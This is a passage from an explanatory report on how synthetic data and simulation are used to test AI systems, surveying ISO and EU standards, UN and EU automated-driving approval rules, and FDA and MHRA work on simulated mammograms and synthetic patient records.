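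Standards should also specify which uncertainties a report includes. For a synthetic test, the report could separate the spread between generators from the effect of changing the assumed shift. Standards should specify the unit of counting as well, because a patient admitted five times contributes five similar records, and an interval calculated as if they came from five separate patients will be too narrow.

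### Generators, updates and access to results

A standard can't approve a generator once and for all, because the same generator can be accurate for one group and 17 points off for another, as happened in the 3S experiments. It can require evidence from tests, such as hiding most of the data for a well-measured group and checking whether the generator recovers the known accuracy. Like ASME V&V 40, it can also require more evidence when a decision depends more on the simulated result.

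The standard must define which changes require retesting. Retraining the model is one, but a new coding system at the hospital can matter just as much, even if the model stays the same. One way to limit the amount of testing would be to repeat the synthetic tests after every change, and the comparisons with real patient data only when the synthetic results change noticeably. This would miss changes that affect performance only on real patients, so some comparisons with real data should also happen on a fixed schedule.

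The standard must specify who runs the tests, who sees the results, and whether developers may see the test cases in advance. Developers know their models best, but they have an interest in choosing tests that make those models look good. An independent tester avoids this problem but costs more.

Model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, are probably the closest thing machine learning has to a data sheet. A model card is a short document describing a model's intended uses, the data used to evaluate it and its performance for different groups of people. Developers usually choose the groups and metrics themselves, so two cards for similar models may not be comparable. A standard could make cards comparable and add curves showing how performance changes under the declared shifts.

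### A protocol for the hospital model

A protocol for the second hospital might look like this, with made-up numbers. A high predicted risk leads to a visit from a specialist nurse, so a missed death means a patient went without extra care, and a false alarm means an unnecessary visit.

| Item | Technical choices | Judgements about acceptable harm |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Adults admitted to the second hospital, with records in its current coding system | Doctors don't use the model if over a third of the record is missing |
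| Shifts | Ages and admission routes follow last year's statistics; in a separate hand-built test, a blood marker loses up to half its predictive weight | The hospital accepts the risk of changes larger than this |
| Coverage | 64 groups, covering every combination of any three factors | Which five factors to include, and so which patients might go unexamined |
| Metrics | Share of deaths flagged, and false alarms for each death flagged, by age band | These two errors matter most to patients and staff |
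| Pass mark | Applies to real outcomes from past patients, at least 100 in each age band | At least 80% of deaths flagged, and at most three false alarms for each |
| Uncertainty | 95% intervals for real results; spread of 20 generators for synthetic results | The lower limit of the interval for deaths flagged must reach 80% |
| Generator check | Hide all but 20 patients aged 70 to 75 and try to recover the measured results | An error above 5 points rules out the generator |
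| Retesting | Synthetic tests after any change to the model or coding; real tests every year | How long doctors may use an updated model before its real test |
| Testers and readers | The hospital's statisticians run the tests and keep the cases from the developer | Doctors and patient representatives see all results, including poor ones |

The protocol combines the two industrial models. Like a data sheet, the synthetic tests report curves and weak spots but set no pass mark, and they help the hospital decide which real outcomes to collect. A pass can be based only on real outcomes, because the earlier evidence doesn't support relying on a generator for kinds of patients that are rare in its training data.

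The statisticians' technical choices, such as the sample size, also influence which models the hospital will reject. If 40 of the 100 patients over 85 died, the model has to flag about 37 of them, or 92%, for the lower limit to reach 80%. With 400 deaths, flagging 84% would be enough.

### What the general standards provide

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are writing a series on testing AI systems, numbered 42119. ISO (2025) published part 2, an overview, in November 2025. It adapts an existing series on software testing and bases the choice of tests on an AI system's risks. The final draft includes sections on test design and coverage (ISO, 2025). The published scope of part 2 does not prescribe simulated tests.

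ISO describes Part 3, on verification and validation, as guidance on approaches "including formal methods, simulation and evaluation", so simulation is one option among several. ISO (2026) still listed Part 3 as a draft. The series also includes a part on *red teaming*, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, and one on systems that answer text prompts with text.

The 24029 series deals with the robustness of neural networks. IEC (2023) describes part 2 as a method for using formal methods, which prove mathematically that a property holds. For the hospital model, the property might be that small measurement errors never change the prediction for patient $x$:

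$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{whenever } |x'_j - x_j| \le \varepsilon_j \text{ for every } j,$$

where $\varepsilon_j$ is the largest error considered in measurement $j$. A successful proof covers every possible $x'$ in the range, which no finite set of tests can do. It doesn't show that the prediction is correct, and exact proofs quickly become expensive for large networks. This standard doesn't prescribe simulated tests either.

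The planned ISO/IEC overview of synthetic data is a technical report. Such reports only provide information, so it won't require anyone to run a synthetic test.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023. Under the framework, organisations should measure performance in conditions similar to those of actual use, and document how far the results apply beyond the conditions of development. They choose their own methods and are not required to use simulated tests. In 2025, NIST published an outline for a possible standard on testing and evaluation.

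The EU AI Act has legal force, but its requirements are also general. The European Commission's *Article 15*, which covers accuracy and robustness, requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy" and developers to declare the level and the metrics in the instructions for use. Systems that keep learning must also limit harmful feedback loops. At the hospital, for example, doctors might save patients the model had flagged, and a model retrained on their records could then learn that such patients are safe without extra care.

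The European Commission's *Article 9* adds that developers must test high-risk systems before sale against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. Setting the pass mark beforehand prevents a developer from lowering it after a disappointing result. Neither article sets a pass mark or requires simulated tests. In most cases, developers may assess their own compliance.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these rules from 2 August 2026, partly because the supporting standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as some in education and law enforcement. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices. A hospital risk model could fall into this second group.

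The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are supposed to supply the details. Their standards become *harmonised* when the Commission publishes a reference to them in the EU's Official Journal. Following a harmonised standard is voluntary, but a developer that does so is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced measures to have key standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

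CEN-CENELEC has finished one standard for the EU AI Act, a quality management standard presented in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the standard's use as a harmonised standard from 14 October 2026. It covers how a company organises and documents its work, and sets no tests of accuracy or robustness.

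The standards that would matter most for simulated testing are further behind. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe a single planned standard for accuracy and robustness, but the committee has since split it. On its project page *AI trustworthiness framework*, the German standards body DIN gives 4 August 2026 as the start of a separate project on accuracy, and it gives the same date for robustness. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the accuracy draft contains requirements and guidance for all sectors. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the European standards to focus on procedure and leave the difficult judgements to developers and, ultimately, to the authorities.

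### General or sector-specific standards

A general standard lets a developer who sells to hospitals and banks use the same terms and report format for both. It also covers sectors too small to write their own standards. Regulation 2026/1744 supports this approach by describing bias, unpredictable behaviour and poor robustness as risks of AI systems that complement those in existing product laws. If every industry reported uncertainty in its own way, buyers and regulators would have more trouble recognising a poor test.

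A general standard can't specify which conditions to vary, because average age matters for the hospital model and rain matters for a car. The errors that people can tolerate differ at least as much. General rules can also duplicate sectoral ones, which is why the same regulation moved machinery to a sectoral approach. The Commission must still write corresponding AI requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by August 2028.

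Most of the procedure could probably be the same across sectors. Any sector can require testers to declare the operating conditions, state their assumptions, separate the sources of uncertainty and retest after updates. People who know the sector need to choose the shifts, factors and metrics, and the evidence required for a generator. Even they may not agree on a pass mark, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt that standards for particular tasks would settle such choices. Automated driving has gone further than most fields in developing its own test standards, including ISO 34505 and ISO/PAS 34506.

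## Automated driving, where virtual testing has entered the rules

In Europe, Japan and many other markets, carmakers can't sell a new type of car until a public authority has approved it. The authority, or a testing organisation working for it (a *technical service*), traditionally runs fixed tests, such as how quickly the car stops. Fixed tests work well for brakes, but a car with an automated driving system makes its own decisions in traffic, and a few dozen test situations cover very little of what it will encounter. Regulators have therefore added simulation to the approval process, alongside physical tests.

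### The UN's five pillars

A working group of the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations developed the method behind the new rules. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, describe its five "pillars":

- *Virtual tests* run the driving software in a simulator.
- *Track tests* put the real car on a closed site with dummies and other vehicles.
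- *Road tests* put it in ordinary traffic.
- An *audit* examines the manufacturer's procedures, its test tools and its safety management system, which is the way the company organises itself to find and fix safety problems.
- *In-service monitoring* collects data from cars after approval.

A simulator can test how an automated car responds when another car cuts in, using thousands of combinations of speed and distance, including ones that would wreck a real car. A few track tests can show whether the real sensors and brakes behave as they did in the simulator. Road tests may reveal a kind of cut-in that nobody thought to simulate, and monitoring can reveal others over many more miles.

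Testers start from the *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the manufacturer declares the system fit to operate, such as city streets without snow. They look for scenarios that represent these conditions, usually in databases of recorded traffic and crashes. Each database tends to cover one region or country, so the European research project SUNRISE built a single point of access to several. A successor project, SYNERGIES, is developing measures of how well the selected scenarios cover the declared conditions.

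Some requirements, such as a minimum following distance, are easy to test this way because a simulator can check them in thousands of scenarios and report a pass or fail for each. A requirement to avoid all "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" collisions is harder to test, because someone first has to decide which collisions those are. The manufacturer therefore submits a *safety case*, a structured argument that the car is safe enough for its declared use, with test results as evidence.

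A safety case may include an estimate of total risk. Suppose scenario $s$ occurs $E_s$ times per hour of driving and leads to a crash with probability $P_s$, and each such crash kills $C_s$ people on average. The expected number of deaths per hour is then

$$R = \sum_s E_s P_s C_s.$$

If hard cut-ins happen once in 100 hours, the simulated car crashes in 1 of every 10,000 cut-ins, and 1 crash in 100 kills someone, cut-ins contribute $10^{-8}$ deaths per hour. The simulator provides the crash probability, but the frequency of cut-ins has to come from traffic data.

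Op den Camp and de Gelder point out that the UN group supplies no methods or tools for applying its framework. They also do not specify how to set the acceptance criteria. Regulations use a competent and careful human driver as the benchmark for the system, and researchers have begun to quantify that comparison by having experts rate people's driving. So far they have a proof of concept for one behaviour, keeping a distance from the car ahead on a highway.

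### The European rules of 2022

The EU put much of this approach into law early, in Regulation 2022/1426. Manufacturers may use simulation, particularly for scenarios that are difficult to create on a track or road. But approval can't rest on simulation alone, and simulated tests can't replace the physical tests that the regulation lists.

Before simulated results count, the manufacturer has to justify its *virtual toolchain*, the set of linked simulation programs in which it tests the car. It must:

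1. describe the whole toolchain, the objective of the tests and how the results will support the case for approval;
2. state its modelling assumptions, the limits that follow from them and the sources of uncertainty;
3. document the real data it used for validation, and show that they cover the functions it wants to simulate;
4. compare simulated outcomes with physical tests, and justify why the remaining difference is acceptable for the test's objective;
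5. report how much the results of any random model vary, and make it possible to repeat a run exactly;
6. keep every version of the toolchain that produced data for approval, and trace each result to the version and set-up behind it;
7. show that the people who validate the toolchain, and those who use it for testing, have the necessary skills.

Exact repetition matters when a simulator generates traffic at random. Without it, an assessor who asks to see a reported crash again might get a different drive with no crash.

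The authority examines the documentation, and the outcome is an "envelope" within which the manufacturer may use the toolchain, much like the validity domain that Braun and colleagues describe. The wording is unclear about who judges the simulation teams. The decision is based on the manufacturer's own demonstration, but the authority may not substitute its judgement "with that of the manufacturer", which seems to give the authority the final decision.

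Much of this evidence comes from the manufacturer, so the self-reporting problem that Barbedienne and colleagues raise remains. If a supplier provides part of the toolchain, the manufacturer must explain what it has done to ensure that part's quality.

The physical tests are a more independent check. The authority must conduct or witness at least a minimum set of them, except those outside the car's declared operating conditions. In one, the car has to avoid a pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h, and in another it follows a vehicle that brakes to a stop at 6 metres per second squared or more. The car also fails if it brakes too hard for a manhole lid or a small branch, so a manufacturer can't pass by making the car stop for everything. The authority chooses the combinations of speed, position and road curvature, which makes it harder to tune the car to one test.

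These tests have pass and fail criteria, but the regulation doesn't fix an acceptable level of overall risk. The manufacturer sets that level and may use any suitable measure, according to *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426 on the Type Approval* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), a voluntary guide from the European Commission's research centre. The regulation gives one example, $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation. The cut-ins described above would account for a tenth of that rate.

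By the $3/n$ rule, showing such a rate directly would take about 30 million hours of driving without a death, or 34 years for 100 cars driving day and night. No test track can provide this evidence, so a manufacturer that chose the example as its target would have to rely heavily on simulation and on the argument in its safety case.

The regulation also requires the manufacturer to show that the car doesn't increase risk compared with manually driven vehicles, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. A car that prevented many rear-end collisions but hit more cyclists when turning right could meet the first condition and still fail the second.

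In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added rules for automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself to a parking space at up to 30 km/h. The EU had allowed driverless vehicles only in small series of up to 1,500 registrations per type per year, and the European Commission wanted to lift this limit for valet parking first. The new tests include stopping for an object behind a curve or at the foot of a ramp. The authority sets the pass criteria, but the manufacturer specifies the smallest road user the system has to detect, and this becomes the test object.

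### A global regulation

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), the forum held two votes on identical sets of rules because the countries belong to two different agreements. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement, whose members accept each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China and has no such mutual recognition.

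Regulation 185 will enter into force around 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the members object. The United Nations sent the formal notice on 30 July 2026, which gave them six months to do so. With the 62 members that AFP counted, 13 objections would stop the regulation. The secretary of the working group also told AFP that it would take effect in January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a shorter estimate of "roughly one month". UN News may have confused entry into force with the notice, which followed about five weeks after the vote.

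The global technical regulation sets no common date for taking effect in national law. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, explains that each country is expected to start its own process to adopt all or part of the text, and to report its reasons if it decides it can't. The agency is also revising its voluntary guidance on automated driving and taking comments until the end of July 2027. China is preparing a national regulation that follows the global draft but adds more detailed provisions.

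Regulation 185 requires credible test environments, an audited safety management system, a safety case and monitoring after approval. It also makes coverage part of the approval decision. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the relevant paragraphs. The company sells software for measuring coverage and benefits from a strict reading, but the quoted text is fairly specific. Manufacturers must explain how they find scenarios for normal driving, critical situations and system failures, and state the "methodology, metrics, and targets" by which they judge coverage of the operational design domain. Assessors then check whether the virtual, track and road tests together cover enough to support the safety case.

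Coverage can refer both to the scenarios and to what the car does in them. Even 500 cut-in scenarios won't test hard braking if the car always leaves such a large gap that it never has to brake hard.

The regulation calls for "reasonable" coverage, and Foretellix expects the targets to vary between manufacturers. One manufacturer might cover every pair of conditions and another every combination of three. Both could call their coverage reasonable, and an assessor would have to decide whether the first had done enough.

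### The authority's own tests

After reviewing the manufacturer's evidence, the authority or its technical service runs *confirmatory tests*, which, unlike the EU's minimum set, depend on the particular system. The European Commission proposed an explanation of the clause in April 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle regulations. Under this proposal, the assessor may choose scenarios based on the system's description and the claims in its safety case. The scenarios can be inside the operational design domain, at its boundary or outside it. For example, if a car's declared conditions exclude snow, a test outside the domain could check whether the car recognises snow and stops safely.

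The proposal also allows virtual confirmatory tests if they stay within the toolchain's scope and capability. These tests cost less than track tests, but they are a weaker check if the authority uses the manufacturer's own simulator, because any flaw in it, such as making pedestrians too easy to detect, will also affect the authority's results.

Another proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), covers what happens when the assessor finds an apparent failure. The manufacturer would repeat the test. If the result is the same, the manufacturer would have to develop a remedy and provide evidence for it. If the result is different, the two sides would discuss the discrepancy and agree on what to do next. Real tests vary, as the pedestrian experiment by Fremont and colleagues showed, so a single successful repeat wouldn't prove that the first failure was a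 mistake. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the engineering association SAE also suggested letting assessors ask for evidence on scenarios the manufacturer had left out.

The working group submitted a full guidance document to the forum's session of 16–20 November 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), it is meant to help manufacturers and authorities apply the rules consistently, and it covers test environments, the structure of the safety case and the evidence for each requirement. An earlier version, GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), put the regulation's text in a table beside explanations and examples, and included a framework for judging the credibility of simulations.

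### Standards for test cases and simulators

Two ISO documents supply some of the detail that the regulations leave out. ISO 34505, published in June 2025, covers how to turn scenarios into test cases. "A car cuts in 20 metres ahead at 50 km/h" is a scenario. A test case also needs an identifier, an objective, inputs, steps, a platform and an expected result (ISO, 2025). For the cut-in, the platform might be a simulator and the expected result that the cars stay at least 2 metres apart.

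The standard also describes criteria for evaluating test cases, such as how frequent, critical and complex the scenario is. These criteria can conflict, since a violent cut-in tests the car much harder than a gentle one but happens much less often. The standard includes methods for assessing coverage and for optimising a prioritised set of cases.

ISO/PAS 34506, published on 7 October 2026, sets out how to qualify the simulator. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue faster than a full international standard. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reports that qualification covers the test environment's performance, development and use. Use matters because even an accurate simulator can give misleading results outside the conditions for which it has been validated.

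ISO (2026) covers both replay tests and closed-loop tests. It doesn't apply to validating individual models, such as those of a sensor or the vehicle's movement, or to evaluating the driving system. A qualified simulator may therefore still contain a poor radar model, and a car tested in it may still be dangerous.

Schütt and colleagues noted a lack of methods for coupled models. A scheme for the whole environment addresses that gap, so leaving out the individual models isn't necessarily a weakness. But a manufacturer still needs evidence about each model. According to Highways News, qualification can support an application under Regulation 185 but doesn't replace the regulation's own requirements.

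### Virtual tests for ordinary cars

Simulation is also entering the assessment of cars with human drivers. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, has a virtual testing protocol for crash protection. It began with *far-side* impacts, which strike the side of the car away from the occupant. The carmaker simulates the impacts, and physical tests of some of them must confirm that the simulation is accurate enough. The simulation can then cover further impacts without physically testing each one. The protocol is a good example of standardised virtual testing, but it concerns belts, airbags and the car's structure, so it provides little evidence about learned driving software.

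UN Regulation No. 171 on driver assistance already has an annex on the credibility of virtual toolchains. In May 2026, France held a workshop on allowing virtual tests in other vehicle regulations. *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) reports that most participants wanted to start from the text on automated driving. They still had to agree on safety margins, levels of credibility and the skills auditors need. Virtual testing would remain an alternative to physical testing.

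### How this compares with the 2023 proposal

Van Breugel and van der Schaar imagined a standardised process for characterising how a model behaves. The driving rules rely less on strict test methods and pass or fail criteria than on safety management, the safety case and monitoring, according to a co-chair of the group that drafted them, cited in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). There is no universal simulated driving exam, so two approved cars may have passed quite different tests, and buyers won't be able to compare their results as they compare crash ratings.

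This avoids two problems with a common test, which would suit some cars better than others and which developers could tune their software to pass. But the system depends heavily on how well assessors can judge a long technical argument. Under the 1958 agreement, a car approved in one country can be sold in the other participating countries without further checks, so a mistake by one authority can put a dangerous car on the roads of many countries.

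The rules weren't written specifically for machine learning either. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, a Warwick engineer who co-led the work on ISO/PAS 34506, calls Regulation 185 "technology neutral". The same requirements apply to systems built on hand-written rules and to neural networks. The regulation can therefore outlast any one design, but learned systems raise some problems of their own.

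In October 2026, Japan asked the working group to consider *end-to-end* systems, in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting the sensor data to deciding how to drive. Its paper lists three difficulties with such a model: seeing how it reaches a decision, reproducing its behaviour and finding the cause of an accident. Japan proposed to identify the issues first and consider amendments afterwards. The same difficulties can arise in simulation. In the experiment with small cars, Lambertenghi and colleagues traced the modular software's failures by giving it the exact positions of the obstacles. An end-to-end model may have no separate step where a tester could supply those positions.

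The Netherlands has suggested regulating AI through a management system for data, training, testing and changes, GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports. One aim is to avoid a new approval for every model update. That would suit developers who update often, but approval would depend even more on the company's procedures and less on tests of the model that is driving.

Supporters expect the new rules to increase trust and efficiency. The UN's Economic Commission for Europe promises "confidence for consumers" and an end to fragmented national approaches. Khastgir and Wayve, a British developer of automated driving, both helped to produce the ISO specification. Khastgir expects it to make safety validation more efficient, and Wayve considers a single recognised standard essential for trust in virtual tests. Wayve also hopes that the specification will expand to cover the latest simulation methods, which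 suggests that the first version doesn't fully cover them.

The efficiency claim is plausible, since a manufacturer could prepare one body of evidence for many countries. It is less clear that a shared procedure makes the evidence better. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) argues that many existing test methods either don't find failures quickly, cheaply and comprehensively, or don't let testers accurately estimate how valid the results are. A manufacturer could therefore document such a method fully and still learn little about its car.

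Several governments treat the rules as a beginning. China's representative welcomed them but said more needed to be done. Britain found that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment provision, and vice versa. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working group plans at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029. The European Commission has listed testing questions for this second phase, including some that the first version didn't address. Richard Damm, who chairs the UN's working party on automated vehicles, denies that the rules were weakened to win broad support, and told AFP that the regulation is "not a compromise on safety".

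There is no evidence yet on whether Regulation 185 improves safety, because no authority can approve a car under it until it enters into force. Nobody knows how often confirmatory tests will contradict manufacturers' simulations, or whether qualified simulators will miss fewer real failures than others. Ratings from the insurers' small overlap crash test can be checked against years of data on road deaths. Automated cars will need a similar record, which would take a long time to build from deaths alone.

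Monitoring could give an earlier indication by counting near misses. The European Commission presented research on possible indicators, using data on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The best indicator, distance to the vehicle ahead, scored 0.883 for telling crashes from normal driving, which means it would rate a crash as more dangerous than a stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. If a simulator predicted one dangerously close approach per 1,000 hours and the approved cars had five, the authority would know that the simulated evidence was too optimistic, possibly before anyone had been hurt.

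## Medicine and finance

A driving simulator can calculate a car's stopping distance from the laws of motion. No comparable equations predict how an illness will develop in a particular patient or whether a customer will repay a loan. Testers in medicine and finance therefore have to simulate people with models that are at least partly statistical. Medical imaging is probably the easiest case, because physics explains how an X-ray machine turns a body into an image, even if it can't predict where a tumour will grow.

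### Testing on simulated mammograms

Researchers at the FDA built M-SYNTH, a set of simulated mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) for testing AI models that look for tumours. Sizikova, Saharkhiz and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge-based in silico models and dataset for the comparative evaluation*, describe two linked simulations. One produces a digital breast $b$ from a list of characteristics $x$, such as its density and the size of any tumour. The other produces an image $r$ of that breast from the settings $y$ of the X-ray machine:

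$$b = D(x), \qquad r = I(b, y).$$

The AI model sees only $r$. The tester can change one entry in $x$ or $y$, keep the rest fixed and measure how well the model then detects tumours. The process has five steps:

1. A program generates a breast with randomly arranged internal structures. The breast belongs to one of four density classes, from fatty to extremely dense.
2. A mechanical simulation compresses it to between 3.5 and 6 cm, as a mammography machine would. The simulation treats the breast as two materials, fat and glandular tissue, with different stiffness.
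3. The program inserts a single mass with spiky edges into half of the breasts, at a random choice from a list of anatomically plausible sites.
4. A physics program tracks X-ray photons through the tissue to a detector modelled on a commercial Siemens machine.
5. The AI model scores each image, and the tester compares the scores with the known presence or absence of a mass.

The dataset contains 44,914 images of 1,200 digital breasts, 300 in each density class. Each breast appears about 37 times, with different masses and doses of radiation. Sizikova and colleagues trained neural networks on some of the images and tested them on others. They measured performance by the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a network gives a higher score to a random image with a mass than to a random image without one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

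| Condition | Values | Effect on detection |
|---|---|---|
| Breast density | Fatty, scattered, heterogeneously dense, extremely dense | Usually best in fatty breasts and worst in extremely dense ones |
| Radius of the mass | 5, 7 or 9 mm (9 mm only in the two less dense classes, because it doesn't fit in the others) | Better for larger masses |
| Density of the mass | 1, 1.06 or 1.1 times that of glandular tissue | Better for denser masses |
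| Radiation dose | 20% to 100% of the recommended dose | Minimal |

The first three results match what doctors see in practice. The result for dose is less certain, because the paper's abstract reports that performance dropped as the dose fell, while its results section describes the effect as minimal. Networks trained on breasts of one density also did worse the more the density of the test breasts differed, so the dataset can show the effect of a distribution shift.

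The effect of breast density is hard to interpret because the densest breasts were also the smallest, as in the real population, and the simulated machine used a higher voltage for the two denser classes. The comparison shows which group of patients the networks perform worst on, but not how much of the difference comes from density alone.

The simulation has a clear advantage for questions about dose. Doctors can't ethically X-ray the same woman five times to see how an AI model copes with each dose, so a comparison on real patients would usually involve different women. Suppose the true AUC is 0.8 and the tester has 50 images at each dose, half of them with a mass. Each measured AUC then has a standard error $\sigma$ of about 0.06. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors at two doses, the standard error of the difference is

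$$\sqrt{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}.$$

With different women at each dose, $\rho$ is zero and the standard error is about 0.085. If the same 50 breasts appear at both doses and $\rho$ is 0.9, the standard error falls to about 0.027, so the tester can detect a much smaller effect of dose without simulating more breasts.

Sizikova and colleagues also explain why they used a physical simulation rather than a learned image generator. Every imaging system loses some details of the body, and a generator trained on its images can't learn what they don't show. Such generators also tend to copy the noise and artefacts of the machine that took the training images. The physical simulation avoids these problems but is slow. Simulating one image took about 3 minutes for an extremely dense breast and 13 for a fatty one, and the whole dataset took about two weeks on a computing cluster.

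### The comparison with real images

Sizikova and colleagues then trained a network on 410 real mammograms from INBreast, a Portuguese dataset, and tested it on M-SYNTH. This network did worse overall than those trained on simulated images, but the trends were similar, with larger and denser masses again easier to find. Pixel brightness also followed reasonably similar distributions in the real and simulated images.

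This is encouraging, but the researchers don't report how the same network's performance varied with these conditions on real images. The lower scores could come from the reality gap or from the small training set, and the experiment can't separate the two. A better check would run the network on real mammograms with known breast densities and mass sizes, and compare the resulting curves with those from M-SYNTH. Sizikova and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and warn that the simulated results may not fully indicate real performance or even real trends.

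The simulated masses are also simpler than real disease. All of them have spiky edges, and none of the breasts contains the clusters of tiny calcium deposits that can be a sign of cancer. A network that missed every cluster could still do well on the test. The study shows that M-SYNTH can be used to find difficult conditions, but not that it can distinguish a good product from a poor one, because two other network designs gave very similar results to the first. *T-SYNTH* (2025) has since added another dataset of synthetic breast images.

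### VICTRE, the earlier simulated trial

The breast and X-ray simulations came from an earlier FDA project, the Virtual Imaging Clinical Trial for Regulatory Evaluation (VICTRE). *Evaluation of Digital Breast Tomosynthesis as Replacement of Full-Field Digital Mammography* (Badano, Graff and colleagues, 2018) used it to compare ordinary mammography, which produces a flat image, with tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into a series of slices.

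A manufacturer had already compared the two types of scan in a human trial to support an application to the FDA. That trial took years and involved 31 radiologists and 400 women at seven sites, who each had both scans and so received two doses of radiation. VICTRE replaced the women with 2,986 digital patients and the radiologists with a computer program. According to *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices*, VICTRE's results compared favourably with those of the human trial.

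The program's task was easier than a radiologist's. *In silico imaging clinical trials* explains that the program was given the shape and location of the possible tumour and only had to decide whether the tumour was there. This may not matter much for deciding which scanner makes tumours easier to see, since the program had the same advantage with both. It matters more for testing an AI model that has to search the whole image. VICTRE's success is therefore good evidence for the X-ray simulation, but it doesn't validate using that simulation to test AI.

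Tomosynthesis might make tumours easier to see without preventing more advanced cancers. The simulated trial also could not test for this, because it had no real patients to follow over time. A separate human trial enrolled more than 100,000 women to find out.

### What the FDA accepts

A developer of mammography AI could presumably use the FDA's 2023 guidance on the credibility of simulations, along with ASME V&V 40, to justify test images like those in M-SYNTH. But the guidance excludes standalone machine learning models, so it does not seem to cover generators trained on hospital records, such as the one in 3S Testing. The FDA therefore has a detailed framework for the simulators that van Breugel and van der Schaar excluded, but much less guidance on the generators they proposed.

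A second document, FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), covers both types of synthetic data. It recommends that developers explain comprehensively how they generated any synthetic data in an application and why the data are fit for purpose. The recommendation sets no quality threshold, so a developer would have to propose and defend one.

The draft is much more specific about real data. It says that test data should generally come from different sites than the development data, and that one site is generally not enough to show that the data represent the intended patients. It adds that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. By that standard, 5,000 synthetic patients generated from the first hospital's records would still count as data from one site.

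The guidance remained a draft in autumn 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalising it is one of the FDA's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October. The agency also plans to draft advice on generative AI, which produces text or images rather than a fixed type of prediction.

The FDA (2026) had already published a discussion paper on such devices in August 2026, and it comes closer to a standard test. Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target* that developers would first test a device on reusable benchmarks, then confirm the results in more realistic clinical settings. The benchmarks would cover skills such as clinical knowledge and recognising emergencies. The second step could involve running the device on past patients' data, or alongside normal care without showing its answers to doctors. The FDA's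 paper is a request for comments and sets no policy.

Synthetic cases would have a limited role in the confirmation stage, where developers could use them to supplement scarce real patient data, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares applications to the FDA, has made a more ambitious proposal, in which a language model would write synthetic cases suited to each hospital and the device would be tested on them every night. These tests could quickly detect a supplier's change to the underlying model, but they would miss changes in the hospital's real patients unless somebody updated the synthetic cases to match.

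The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics welcomes this as cheaper and more informative. Lenz points out that the agency has suggested similar trade-offs before but has been reluctant to make them.

It isn't clear whether the FDA has ever cleared an AI device mainly on synthetic tests. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, none using generative AI, but this count doesn't show what evidence each application contained. Such a clearance seems unlikely for a diagnostic model, because the draft guidance emphasises real data from several sites. Public summaries could settle the question if they stated how much of the test data was synthetic.

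### The British approach

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has worked more directly on learned synthetic data. With Brunel University, it produced artificial patient records based on anonymised data from family doctors. UKAuthority's *MHRA creates synthetic datasets for research* reports that the agency considers such datasets valuable for developing and testing medical AI. A dataset from a regulator avoids one problem with self-reporting, since the developer can't choose a generator that favours its own model. But the artificial patients still reflect the practices that supplied the records.

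The MHRA and the PHG Foundation, a health policy organisation, also convened an expert group, which led to Reich and colleagues' *Synthetic data for development of AI as a medical device* (2025). The paper sets out considerations for manufacturers and the bodies that assess them, and states that these aren't official MHRA guidance. The PHG Foundation stresses that synthetic data need particular care when they form a substantial part of the evidence for a device. ASME V&V 40 takes the same approach to simulations.

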